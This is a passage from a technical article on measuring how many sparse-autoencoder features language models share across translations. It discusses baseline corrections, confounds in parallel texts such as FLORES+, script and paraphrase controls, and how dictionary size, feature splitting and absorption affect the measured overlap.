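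Random overlap grows with the length of the feature list, so it is not always negligible. If a paragraph activates 2,000 of 16,384 features, the formula gives a random overlap of 0.065 instead of 0.0007.

### Correcting for the baseline

An unrelated-text baseline directly measures the effect of common features. Researchers can subtract the baseline $J_0$ from the overlap $J$, divide $J$ by $J_0$, or calculate the fraction of the possible improvement over the baseline that the model achieves, $(J - J_0)/(1 - J_0)$. For Karne's averages of $J = 0.39$ and $J_0 = 0.13$, these calculations give 0.26, 3.0 and 0.30.

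The choice can decide which of two models comes out ahead. These numbers are invented:

| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between translations, $J$ | 0.20 | 0.34 | Larger |
| Baseline, $J_0$ | 0.05 | 0.20 | Larger |
| $J - J_0$ | 0.15 | 0.14 | Smaller |
| $J / J_0$ | 4.0 | 1.7 | Smaller |
| $(J - J_0)/(1 - J_0)$ | 0.158 | 0.175 | Larger |
| $(f - f_0)/(1 - f_0)$ | 0.263 | 0.261 | About equal |

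The last row uses the same data but converts both overlaps to shared fractions first. It has the clearest interpretation of the four corrections. Suppose that, out of $a$ active features, $g$ are active whatever the text is about, and the rest depend on its subject. If a share $s$ of the subject-dependent features is also active on the translation, the number in common is $g + s(a - g)$. Dividing by $a$, and writing $f_0$ for $g/a$, gives

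$$f = f_0 + s(1 - f_0) \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

The correction therefore recovers the share of subject-dependent features that the two languages have in common. For Karne's averages, $f$ is 0.56 and $f_0$ is 0.23, so $s$ is 0.43. Applying the correction to the Jaccard overlap gives 0.30, which has no equally simple meaning. The derivation is idealised, since many real features are active on some unrelated texts but not on others. Still, the correction is a better basis for comparing models than the ratio, which becomes unstable when the baseline is small. Lowering the baseline from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles the ratio but hardly changes the corrected value.

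If two models have the same baseline, every correction in the table puts them in the same order. The three sizes of Gemma 3 that Karne compared had nearly the same baseline.

The baseline also has to come from the same kind of text as the overlap. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, followed up on the Claude measurement after noticing that overlap increased with text length. This could be because features unrelated to meaning accumulate, or because the model builds a fuller representation as it processes more text.

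To separate the two, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs in English and French. Last sentences tended to overlap more than first sentences when the paragraphs were translations of each other, and less when they were unrelated. They take this as evidence for the fuller representation, though they present the work as preliminary. Subtracting a baseline measured on opening sentences would therefore remove too much from the overlap between later ones.

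Another approach is to change how much each feature counts. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026), which measures vocabulary overlap between languages, notes that the plain Jaccard formula counts rare items as much as common ones and that collections of unequal size distort the result. Its remedies include weighting each token by its frequency and drawing equal-sized samples from each language.

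Equal samples would help with features too, but common features would need less weight, unlike common words, which are an important part of a vocabulary. A feature active on almost every text is weak evidence of whether two texts mean the same thing. This weighting would lower the baseline before any subtraction, so the choice of correction would matter less.

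## The choice of parallel texts

An unrelated-text baseline corrects for features that are active on almost any text. It does not correct for other similarities besides meaning between a text and its translation, such as topic, phrasing, and the names and numerals that can match in the Claude paragraphs.

### What translations share besides meaning

| What a text and its translation share | Does an unrelated-text baseline remove it? |
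|---|---|
| Punctuation and layout | Yes, if the unrelated text has the same format |
| Register, such as news or travel advice | Yes, if the unrelated text comes from the same kind of source |
| Topic | No, unless the unrelated text is on the same topic |
| Names and numerals | No |
| Phrasing that the translator carried over | No |

Features for layout can be among the most widely shared. Bogdanov and Huang inspected the features that were most consistently active across languages just before the answer to a maths problem. Some responded to the full stop or colon between the reasoning and the answer. One responded to the word that introduces the answer, such as "is" in English or "ist" in German, and others to the start of a new step. Such features are expected at that point in a solution, so the inspection does not show how much they add to the overlap elsewhere. Using solutions to other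 problems as the baseline, rather than news articles, would remove most of this contribution, because those solutions also have steps and an answer.

Names are harder to remove. Many researchers take their parallel texts from FLORES+, a collection of English sentences from news, educational and travel sites with human translations into more than 200 languages. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) made mock translations of these sentences that contained only the names from each one and some filler. The mock translations scored above zero on standard measures of similarity to the real translations in every language tested, all of which use the Latin alphabet. A feature that responds to the spelling of a name could likewise be active on both an English sentence and its translation.

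Topic is the largest item in the table that a baseline usually doesn't remove. For example, "The committee voted to approve the budget on Tuesday" might be mistranslated to say that the committee rejected the budget. The two sentences make opposite claims, but features for committees, votes and budgets would probably be active on both. Few of those features would be active on an unrelated sentence about tennis. Overlap above the baseline is therefore evidence that a model represents the same subject matter in both languages, but only weak evidence that it represents the same claim.

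Translators also tend to keep the original's order of ideas and sentence divisions. FLORES+ is always translated from English, so its Russian and Serbian versions may resemble each other partly because both follow the same English sentence. Translation can change the register. Taguchi and colleagues found that the Japanese sentences in FLORES+ consistently use a polite style typical of speech, although the originals come from written sources. Such a mismatch could lower the overlap for reasons unrelated to meaning.

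### Changing script, wording and language separately

Karne built a set of texts to measure how much each kind of difference matters. It uses Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one script into the other, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in script.

Karne took 300 FLORES+ sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, and converted the Serbian ones from Cyrillic to Latin script. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded each English sentence and translated the new version into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers then checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning and sounded natural, and corrected those that did not. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one in the same language and script whose length differed by at most three words.

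For each of the resulting 3,600 texts, Karne recorded which features were active on the last token in every layer of Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the Jaccard overlap averaged across layers, and the equivalent shared fraction, converted as in the previous section.

| What differs | Texts compared | Jaccard overlap | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 84% |
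| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

The overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Overlap between the two scripts stayed high until it dropped sharply near the output, while overlap between Serbian and Russian declined throughout the second half of the model. Overlap between English paraphrases hardly changed with depth.

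The figure of 0.50 for language comes from Serbian and Russian, which are an easy case because they are related and Karne compared them in the same alphabet. English and Chinese would probably overlap less.

The 0.39 is more informative than it would be with ordinary translations, because Claude translated a reworded sentence and the Russian text is therefore less likely to follow the phrasing of the English original. The Russian text still has the same topic and mentions the same people and quantities, since Karne told Claude to keep names, numbers and technical terms. The unrelated partners match in length but not in topic, so the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 includes features for topics and names. One such feature, labeled "male names", was active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence about two injured men, Edgar Veguilla and Kristoffer Schneider.

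Only the English–Russian comparison has a baseline that can be subtracted. For the script comparison, Karne's baseline was a Serbian sentence and an unrelated Russian one, both in Cyrillic, which shows how much overlap a shared alphabet produces by itself. Correcting the 0.73 would require unrelated Serbian sentences, one in each script.

The three kinds of change do not act independently. If they did, about 43% of features (0.84 × 0.77 × 0.67) would survive all three. The measured share is 56%, even though English and Russian differ more than Serbian and Russian. Features that are active on nearly any text survive every change, which explains part of the difference. The rest of the difference suggests that some features are generally fragile, and that those lost when the wording changes would often be lost when the language changes too.

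### A paraphrase as the reference point

Two texts with the same meaning can be expected to have an overlap below 1, so 0.39 is not as low as it may look. Even within English, rewording a sentence lowered the overlap to 0.63, with native speakers checking the meaning.

At the average overlaps, an English sentence with 22 active features would share about 17 of them with its English paraphrase and 12 with its Russian paraphrase. The Russian paraphrase loses about ten features, but the English one also loses about five, so attributing all ten to the change of language would double its apparent effect.

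The paraphrase score is not a strict upper limit. A close translation may preserve details that a free paraphrase changes, and the two Serbian scripts overlapped more than the English paraphrases did. But without a same-language reference, a low score between two languages could mean either that the model processes them separately or that its features are sensitive to small changes in any text. Lindsey and colleagues reported no such reference for the Claude models. They compared unrelated paragraphs, which shows only how much overlap to expect when texts have different meanings.

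Sensitivity to wording can change with model size, which matters when comparing models. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared 30 short English sentences with their paraphrases in five Gemma 3 models. The feature overlap fell from 0.63 in the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, to 0.48 in the largest, with 27 billion. Karne suggests that larger models have finer-grained features, which distinguish paraphrases that a smaller model treats alike. If so, a larger model could have a lower cross-language score even if it shares features between languages just as much as a smaller one.

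### Why romanized text gives a different result

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about script. They automatically converted FLORES+ sentences from nine languages, including Hindi, Russian and Chinese, to Latin letters. In Llama 3.2 1B, the features they linked to a language in its usual script and to its romanized form typically had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3. The features for the romanized forms also had almost no overlap with those for English. Even removing the accents from romanized text replaced many of the features.

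The results differ mainly because the two studies counted different features. Karne compared every feature active on a sentence, while Verma and colleagues used SAE-LAPE to select only features associated with a particular language. As the previous section explained, that method's frequency rule excludes nearly all features for particular subjects. The method would also exclude a feature that was equally active in all languages. It therefore removes most of the features that could show common meaning across scripts.

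The selection also depends on the other languages in the sample. Verma and colleagues ran it separately on the original and the romanized texts. In the original texts, a feature for Devanagari letters is a good marker of Hindi and a few related languages. No romanized text uses Devanagari, so that feature cannot appear on the list for romanized Hindi, which has to consist of features that distinguish it from other languages in Latin letters. This difference explains some of the low overlap.

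Many people write Serbian in Latin letters, but text romanized by a conversion program may be rare in training data. Romanization can also remove information. Many Chinese words with different characters have the same spelling in Latin letters, especially without tone marks, so the meaning can be less clear than in the original.

Part of the difference may come from the models and their dictionaries. When Karne repeated the Serbian experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between scripts was 0.48 instead of 0.73, but still the highest of the four comparisons.

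The two sets of results are compatible, because a model could use script-specific features to identify Hindi and script-independent features to represent what a Hindi sentence is about. Verma and colleagues conclude that models process different scripts through disjoint subspaces, but their measurement supports this only for the features that identify a language.

### Text length and tokenization

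The differences in token count between Karne's languages come from how finely Gemma's tokenizer splits words. It uses about 1.2 tokens per word for English, 1.9 for Russian, 2.0 for Serbian in Latin letters and 2.3 for Serbian in Cyrillic.

Karne tested whether differences in token count affect overlap by comparing Serbian sentences written in both Cyrillic and Latin script. The Cyrillic version had 5.4 more tokens on average. Pairs with a larger difference tended to have slightly lower overlap, but the correlation was only −0.17, so differences in token count account for about 3% of the variation in overlap across pairs.

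However, the test has a narrow range. An English sentence and its Serbian Cyrillic translation differ by about 19 tokens on average, and Karne did not report the same correlation for that pair. Karne also counted features only on the last token, which is often the same in every language because most of the sentences end in a full stop. A count over the whole text, like the one for the Claude models, would be more sensitive to length.

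Tokenization is a smaller problem for comparisons within a family like Gemma 3, because Karne used one tokenizer for all sizes. Differences in text length also make scores from separate studies hard to compare. Karne's earlier sentences had 7 to 13 words in English and the later ones had about 21, while Lindsey and colleagues used whole paragraphs.

### How the texts could produce a rise with model size

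A small model may handle one of the languages poorly. If it cannot interpret a Serbian sentence, the features active on that sentence may resemble those for an unrelated one. Suppose that two models both have an overlap of 0.40 on translations they can interpret and 0.10 on those they cannot. If the smaller model can interpret 60% of the sentences and the larger one 95%, their average overlaps will be 0.28 and 0.385. The larger model would appear to share more features between languages, although both have the same overlap on text they can interpret.

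Whether that is an error depends on what the result is used to claim. The larger model does process these texts more similarly across languages, but the result would not show that it represents what it knows in a more language-independent way. As with Chinese in the Claude comparison, more training data might close the gap without extra parameters.

Verma and colleagues found that comprehension and overlap rose together in one comparison. They asked models to translate romanized text into English and scored the results with BERTScore, which is higher when a translation more closely matches a reference. For romanized Hindi, the score rose from 0.14 in Llama 3.2 1B to 0.42 in Llama 3 8B. The overlap between a language's usual script and its romanized form rose from about 0.11 to 0.25 across the languages tested.

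Verma and colleagues emphasise that the overlap remained low even in the larger model, which translated romanized Russian nearly as well as Russian in Cyrillic (0.67 against 0.75). This is good evidence that poor comprehension is not the only cause of low overlap, but better comprehension could still be the cause of the increase.

Translation quality could have a similar effect, especially in languages with few speakers online. Taguchi and colleagues asked one native speaker for each of four languages to check the first 50 sentences of FLORES+.

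| Language | Correct sentences out of 50 | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 76% |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 70% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 64% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 40% |

FLORES+ has a claimed score above 90%, but its creators did not define their formula in detail. Taguchi and colleagues had to devise their own, so the scores are not exactly comparable. Still, some of the errors were serious. In one English sentence, the police ask protesters to return to the pavement because of the traffic. The Jinghpaw version keeps the time, 11:20, and a request to move aside, but ends with people organising houses that block the road. Any overlap in features between these two sentences would come more from their topic and the time of day than from their meaning.

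New translations by a strong model also need checking. The native speakers in Karne's study objected to the meaning of 74 of the 300 Serbian paraphrases, but only 10 of the Russian ones. Most of the corrections changed only a few words. Lindsey and colleagues also relied on a model's translations, but into French and Chinese, and Claude had far more text to learn from in those languages than in Serbian.

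A bad translation probably lowers the overlap in any model. It favours the larger model only if that model is better at recovering the intended meaning. It could also favour the smaller model, because a larger model with finer features might represent the error more faithfully and so share fewer features between the translation and the original. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that translation errors in benchmarks mainly shift the scores of all systems and have little effect on their ranking. That is reassuring for comparisons between models, but those scores measure how many questions models answer correctly, and overlap may behave differently.

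### The same models with different pairs of texts

In Karne's earlier experiment, whether overlap appeared to rise with model size depended on the choice of texts. The table compares the smallest and largest of the five Gemma 3 models. The last two columns show the overlap after subtracting the overlap between unrelated sentences in the same languages and scripts.

| Texts compared | 270M | 27B | 270M, minus baseline | 27B, minus baseline |
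|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Serbian sentence in both scripts | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| A Serbian sentence and a paraphrase in the other script | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| An English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The raw overlap rises, stays nearly flat or falls, depending on the row. Karne suggests that two effects cancel out in the middle row. Larger models may be better at recognising the same content in another script, but also more sensitive to the choice of words.

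Using paraphrases in the same script as a reference helps to separate these effects. Let $J_{\text{cross}}$ be the overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase in the other script, and $J_{\text{same}}$ the overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script. After subtracting the matching baselines $B_{\text{cross}}$ and $B_{\text{same}}$, the ratio

$$r = \frac{J_{\text{cross}} - B_{\text{cross}}}{J_{\text{same}} - B_{\text{same}}}$$

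is 1 if changing the script costs nothing beyond the cost of rewording. Applied to Karne's averages for the two scripts, it gives 0.56, 0.78, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.89 for the five models in order of size. The middle row therefore hides a real improvement, and most of it occurs between the two smallest models.

These numbers come from 30 sentences, and the ratio for the smallest model is unstable because its paraphrases overlapped only slightly more than unrelated sentences did. The study did not compare English sentences with their Serbian translations, so it shows a rise across scripts, not across languages. Much of the improvement after subtracting the baseline comes from a fall in the baseline itself, from 0.42 to 0.21 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts. Karne's later study, which used longer sentences and smaller dictionaries, found nearly equal baselines in three sizes of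 Gemma 3, so the fall may depend on the sentences or the dictionaries as well as on the models.

### Selecting items that a model can solve

Researchers can exclude texts that a model fails to understand by keeping only the problems it solves in every language. Bogdanov and Huang apply a filter of this kind. The filter is sensible when studying a single model, but it gives each model in a comparison a different set of texts.

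Suppose two models both have an overlap of 0.50 on every easy problem and 0.30 on every hard one. The smaller model solves only the 100 easy problems in all languages, so its average is 0.50. The larger one also solves 100 hard problems in all languages, which lowers its average to 0.40. The filter makes the larger model look less multilingual. If the hard problems had the higher overlap, perhaps because their solutions contain more formulas, the same filter would make the average overlap rise with model size.

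Keeping only the problems a model solves in every language can also raise the measured overlap, because those may tend to be the problems it processes more similarly across languages. The effect would be largest for a weak model, since the filter removes more of its problems.

When the texts are the models' own solutions, they may also be more closely parallel for one model than for another. A larger model may write the same steps in the same order in every language, while a smaller one may solve the problem differently in each. The larger model would then show higher overlap because its texts are more similar, even if both models had equally multilingual features.

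### Controls that would separate these explanations

The simplest control for item selection is to give every model the same prewritten texts and report the overlap on three sets of items: all items, those every model solves, and those only the larger model solves. If the larger model still has more overlap on the items every model solves, item selection cannot explain the difference.

Each model's comprehension of each language needs a separate test, such as translating the texts into English or answering questions about them. Researchers could then compare the models on texts that both handle equally well. If a rise in shared features disappears in this comparison, it would reflect knowledge of the languages, whereas a rise that remains would be better evidence of a change in how the models represent meaning. It would also help to use only languages that both models have been shown to know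 well.

Researchers need nearly correct translations to separate the effect of meaning from that of topic, names and layout. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) takes 1,212 English–Greek pairs from FLORES+ and creates 1,850 Greek variants, each with one deliberate error. A researcher could measure how many features each English sentence shares with the correct Greek version and with an incorrect one. *XQ-MEval* (2026) combines up to five errors in a translation, so researchers could also test whether overlap falls steadily as more of the meaning changes. A small difference for one error would be hard to interpret, because most of the sentence is still right, but if even five errors made no difference, the overlap would have little to do with what the sentence claims.

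Parallel texts need a separate control for names. Replacing the names in one language with different ones would show how much of the overlap comes from names. This control is especially useful when comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model may know that a name in Cyrillic or Chinese characters refers to the same person as the English spelling, while a smaller one can use only the written form.

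The previous section suggested giving common features less weight, as *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) does to match terms between datasets. This weighting would not replace the test with changed names. A feature for one particular person is rare, so the weighting would make a shared name count for more.

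## Dictionary size, feature splitting and what the dictionary leaves out

Even with ideal texts, the measured overlap depends on the sparse dictionary. For the same model, one dictionary might have one feature for "large" that covers every language, another might have a separate feature for each language, and a third might have none.

### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Bricken and colleagues. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

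Ameisen and colleagues ran into the same problem with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grew. If features can differ this much between English prompts that lead to the same word, a low overlap between English and Chinese may have little to do with language.

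The effect of splitting on the overlap depends on where the features split. Suppose an English text and its French translation each activate 10 shared features and 5 that are specific to the language. These are some of the things a larger dictionary could do:

| Change in the larger dictionary | Shared features | Specific features per language | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
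| 4 shared features split by language | 6 | 9 | 6/24 = 0.25 |
| All 10 shared features split by meaning, and both halves are active in both languages | 20 | 5 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| All 10 shared features split by meaning, and the same half is active in both languages | 10 | 5 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| All the specific features split by meaning, and both halves are active | 10 | 10 | 10/30 = 0.33 |

When a feature has split in two, both halves are more likely to be active if the count covers a whole paragraph, as it did for the Claude models. A paragraph about mathematics may mention both algebra and geometry, but a single token rarely concerns both.

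A split by meaning can also produce the same overlap as a split by language. Suppose 4 shared features split into pairs such as "large" and "huge", and the translator chose the stronger word each time. The two texts would activate different features in each pair, and the overlap would again be 6/24. An English paraphrase with the same change of wording would show the same drop, which is another reason to measure overlap within one language as well.

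Features can split by language because the training loss penalises active features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time.

The same could happen with concepts and languages. If a small dictionary represents a French word with the features "large" and "French", and its English equivalent with "large" and "English", the overlap is 1/3. If a larger dictionary has the features "large in French" and "large in English", the overlap is zero, even though the model adds the same "large" direction in both cases. This incentive is limited, however, because when several concepts are active on a token, combining just one of them with the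 language makes the separate "French" feature unnecessary, so the others can stay shared.

Leask and colleagues found evidence that some features in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, are combinations of simpler ones. They trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, which suggests that many features were not simply combinations.

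### Feature absorption

A feature can also stop responding to some cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption and traces it to the same sparsity penalty.

One example is the word "short", which starts with S. A dictionary could represent it with two active features, "starts with S" and "short". But it can get the same reconstruction with one, by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general "starts with S" feature inactive on that word. The general feature then seems to mean "starts with S", but it has an exception that nobody would guess from its usual behaviour.

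Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial dataset made from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them exactly. When one direction occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE's feature for the general direction stayed inactive whenever the narrower direction was present.

One feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". The feature for "short" aligned only about a fifth as closely with the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the first letter. Removing the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature eliminated that feature's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

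Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active features per token. Their measure probably misses many cases, because it counts absorption only when the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place.

They tested spelling rather than translation, but the same mechanism could affect an overlap count. Every dog is an animal, so a feature for the French word "chien" could absorb the general "animal" feature while the English word "dog" still activates it. The model would represent "animal" in both languages, but the count would include the feature only for English. In the example above, if French word features absorb 2 of the 10 shared features, the English text still activates 15 features, the French text activates 13, and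 8 are shared. The overlap falls from 0.50 to 8/20, or 0.40.

Some of the gaps Karne found in Gemma 3 27B resemble absorption. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a Polish skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. In a layer near the output, features with content labels missed 25.6% of cases in Latin-script Serbian and 34.6% in Cyrillic.

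Absorption is only one possible explanation for the misses. Under absorption, a more specific feature would be active in place of the missing one, but Karne suggests that a more general feature may be active instead. Checking which features are active in these cases would help decide between the two. Some misses may not be errors. When Karne checked 60 of them by hand, the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences.

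### Why no dictionary size is the correct one

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only split features that smaller ones already had. If so, researchers could stop at the size where the concepts seemed about right. The test adds features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a technique they call stitching. If an added feature improves the reconstruction, it contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. A feature that makes the reconstruction worse repeats information already there, and can replace the matching features instead.

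To avoid testing every combination, Leask and colleagues sorted features by how closely their direction matched that of any feature in the smaller dictionary. When they doubled a GPT-2 dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features (43%) had no close match in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Where that feature was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere.

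A small dictionary leaves out some features, and a large one combines features that a smaller one keeps separate. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes for each task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models, but there is no obvious way to keep this problem from affecting an overlap count.

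A larger dictionary does not reliably separate meanings either. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) studied words with several meanings, such as "bank", in dictionaries for GPT-2. Depending on the layer, 18–32% of the active features hardly distinguished between the meanings, and the proportions were nearly the same with 128,000 features as with 32,000.

They interpret these features as responses to the form of a word, which fits some of the features better than others. One was about equally active on both senses of 232 different words, and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. It looks more like a feature that responds to a wide range of inputs than one that recognises a word. This affects overlap, because a feature for the spelling "bank" would usually be inactive on a French translation, while a very common feature would probably be active on both texts and on unrelated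 ones too.

Even two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the random starting weights. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features also appeared in dictionaries trained from different starting weights. SAEs with the TopK activation function, which keeps a fixed number of features per token, varied more than those with ReLU, even at the same sparsity.

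Overlap scores may be more stable than individual features. A researcher runs both texts through the same dictionary, so the score could stay the same even if most of the features changed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that reappear from one training run to the next account for most of the reconstruction. The unstable ones are mostly rare features that respond to surface forms.

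But a Jaccard overlap gives unimportant features the same weight as important ones, and features for surface forms are likely to be specific to one language. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features tend to lie in the same regions of the model's activity space in every run, though their individual directions differ. So the dictionary from one run might divide such a region by language, and the dictionary from another by topic. Training several dictionaries per model and reporting the spread of the overlap would show how much this affects the measured overlap.

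### Karne's test with a larger dictionary

The main experiment on Gemma 3 27B used dictionaries with 16,384 features per layer. To measure the effect of dictionary size, Karne repeated it with about 262,000 features per layer, using the same sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Overlap was lower throughout, but the order of the four comparisons (script, wording, language and meaning) and the pattern across layers were nearly the same. Karne shows the drop in a graph but doesn't report its size.

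Karne attributes the drop in overlap to sparser activation in the larger dictionary, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If two texts each activate 20 features and share 10, the overlap is 10/30. If they each activate 10 and share 5, the overlap is 5/15, which is the same. The overlap falls only if the shared features decrease by a larger proportion than the rest, or split into features that the texts no longer share.

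Overlap also fell between English sentences and their English paraphrases, so splitting by language cannot fully explain the drop either. At least part of it must come from features becoming more sensitive to wording or small differences in meaning. Absorption may also contribute, since it is more common in larger dictionaries.

The test supports Karne's finding that script matters less than language in this model. It is weaker evidence that comparisons between models are reliable. A change of dictionary that affects all four comparisons within one model in the same way can leave their order unchanged, but a comparison between two models may use dictionaries that differ by just such a change.

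### Rules for matching dictionaries between models

The obvious remedy is to give both models equivalent dictionaries, but "equivalent" could mean at least four things. The dictionaries could have the same number of features, the same number of features per residual stream dimension, the same L0 (average number of active features per token) or the same reconstruction error.

These conditions cannot all hold. If the larger model's residual stream is four times as wide, two dictionaries of the same size will differ by a factor of four in features per entry. The error is also not a free choice. For a given model and training method, it depends mainly on the dictionary size and L0, as Leask and colleagues' dictionaries for GPT-2 show:

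| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

A researcher can therefore choose two settings for each model, its dictionary size and its L0. Together these determine the error, so if two models have the same size and L0, their errors will match only by coincidence. Matching L0 and error instead leaves no control over the size. Matching the error can also require a much larger dictionary, since in the last three rows a 16-fold increase in size lowered the error by only 30%.

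Each rule could bias the comparison in its own way:

| What the dictionaries have in common | Likely difference in the larger model's dictionary | Possible effect on the larger model's overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Coarser features, and more left out | Too high if one broad feature covers several languages |
| Features per residual-stream entry | More features in total | Too low if features split more, but too high if the model's concepts outnumber them |
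| L0 | Less room for everything active on a token | Too high if it omits language-specific details, too low if absorption increases |
| Reconstruction error | More features, a higher L0 or both | Too low if features split, too high if more common features are active |

Karne used dictionaries of 16,384 features with a low L0 for Gemma 3 at 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, so the dictionaries match in size and roughly in L0. If the larger models represent more concepts, their features may be coarser, which would tend to raise their overlap. Overlap in Gemma 3 27B was higher with the smaller dictionary, which is consistent with this.

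The best approach is probably to measure each model with several dictionary sizes and see whether the answer depends on the rule. These overlaps are invented:

| Dictionary size | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 64,000 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 256,000 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

When the two dictionaries are the same size, the larger model's overlap between languages is always 0.06 higher. If its dictionary is four times as large as the smaller model's, the difference shrinks to 0.02 (0.32 against 0.30). If it is 16 times as large, the larger model's overlap is 0.02 lower. A researcher who published only one of these comparisons could therefore report either a rise or a fall with model size. Higher overlap at every reasonable pairing of dictionary sizes would be much stronger evidence that the larger model shares more features. Each dictionary size also needs its own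 baseline from unrelated texts, because splitting a broad feature such as "mathematics" can reduce the overlap between those texts too.

### How the rules apply to the Claude dictionaries

If Lindsey and colleagues used the largest dictionary for 18L as well as for Haiku, the two dictionaries differed in size, L0 and error. Anthropic has not published the width of either model's residual stream, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of features per dimension.

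Matching by size would probably widen the gap between the models, since Karne's result suggests that Haiku's larger dictionary lowered its overlap. The effect may be modest, though. If overlap falls by the same amount with every doubling, a threefold increase in dictionary size would produce about 40% of the drop that Karne's 16-fold increase did.

Matching the models by error would probably have the opposite effect. To bring Haiku's error down from 21.7% to 18L's level of about 11.5%, Anthropic would have to give Haiku a much larger dictionary, a higher L0 or both. If the error fell as slowly as it did in the larger GPT-2 dictionaries, even 16 times as many features would only reduce it to about 15%. Going by Karne's result, the extra features would lower Haiku's overlap, so the gap between the models would probably shrink.

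Matching by L0 might shrink it too. Cutting the number of active features per token in Haiku's dictionary from 235 to 88 would leave out more of the model's activity and, judging by Chanin and colleagues' results, increase absorption. It would also make common features less likely to appear in both lists. But the features that disappeared could be mainly specific to one language, which would raise the overlap.

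The published comparison therefore probably understates the gap by one reasonable standard and overstates it by another, so it has no consistent bias in Haiku's favour. Anthropic could narrow the range of estimates with dictionaries it already has. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features for 18L and 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku, so Anthropic could compare the models using at least one pair of equal size and see how each model's overlap changes as its dictionary grows.

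### The text used to train the dictionary

If most of the text used to train a dictionary is English, features that help with English reduce the total error most, so the dictionary may have few features for anything that appears only in another language.

The imbalance between languages can be very large. Karne cites web statistics in which English accounts for about 40–45% of pages, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for 0.2–0.27%. If a billion tokens of dictionary training text had similar proportions, only about 2.5 million would be Serbian. A feature needed on one Serbian token in 10,000 would then be needed on about 250 tokens in the training text, while an equally common English feature would be needed on more than 40,000.

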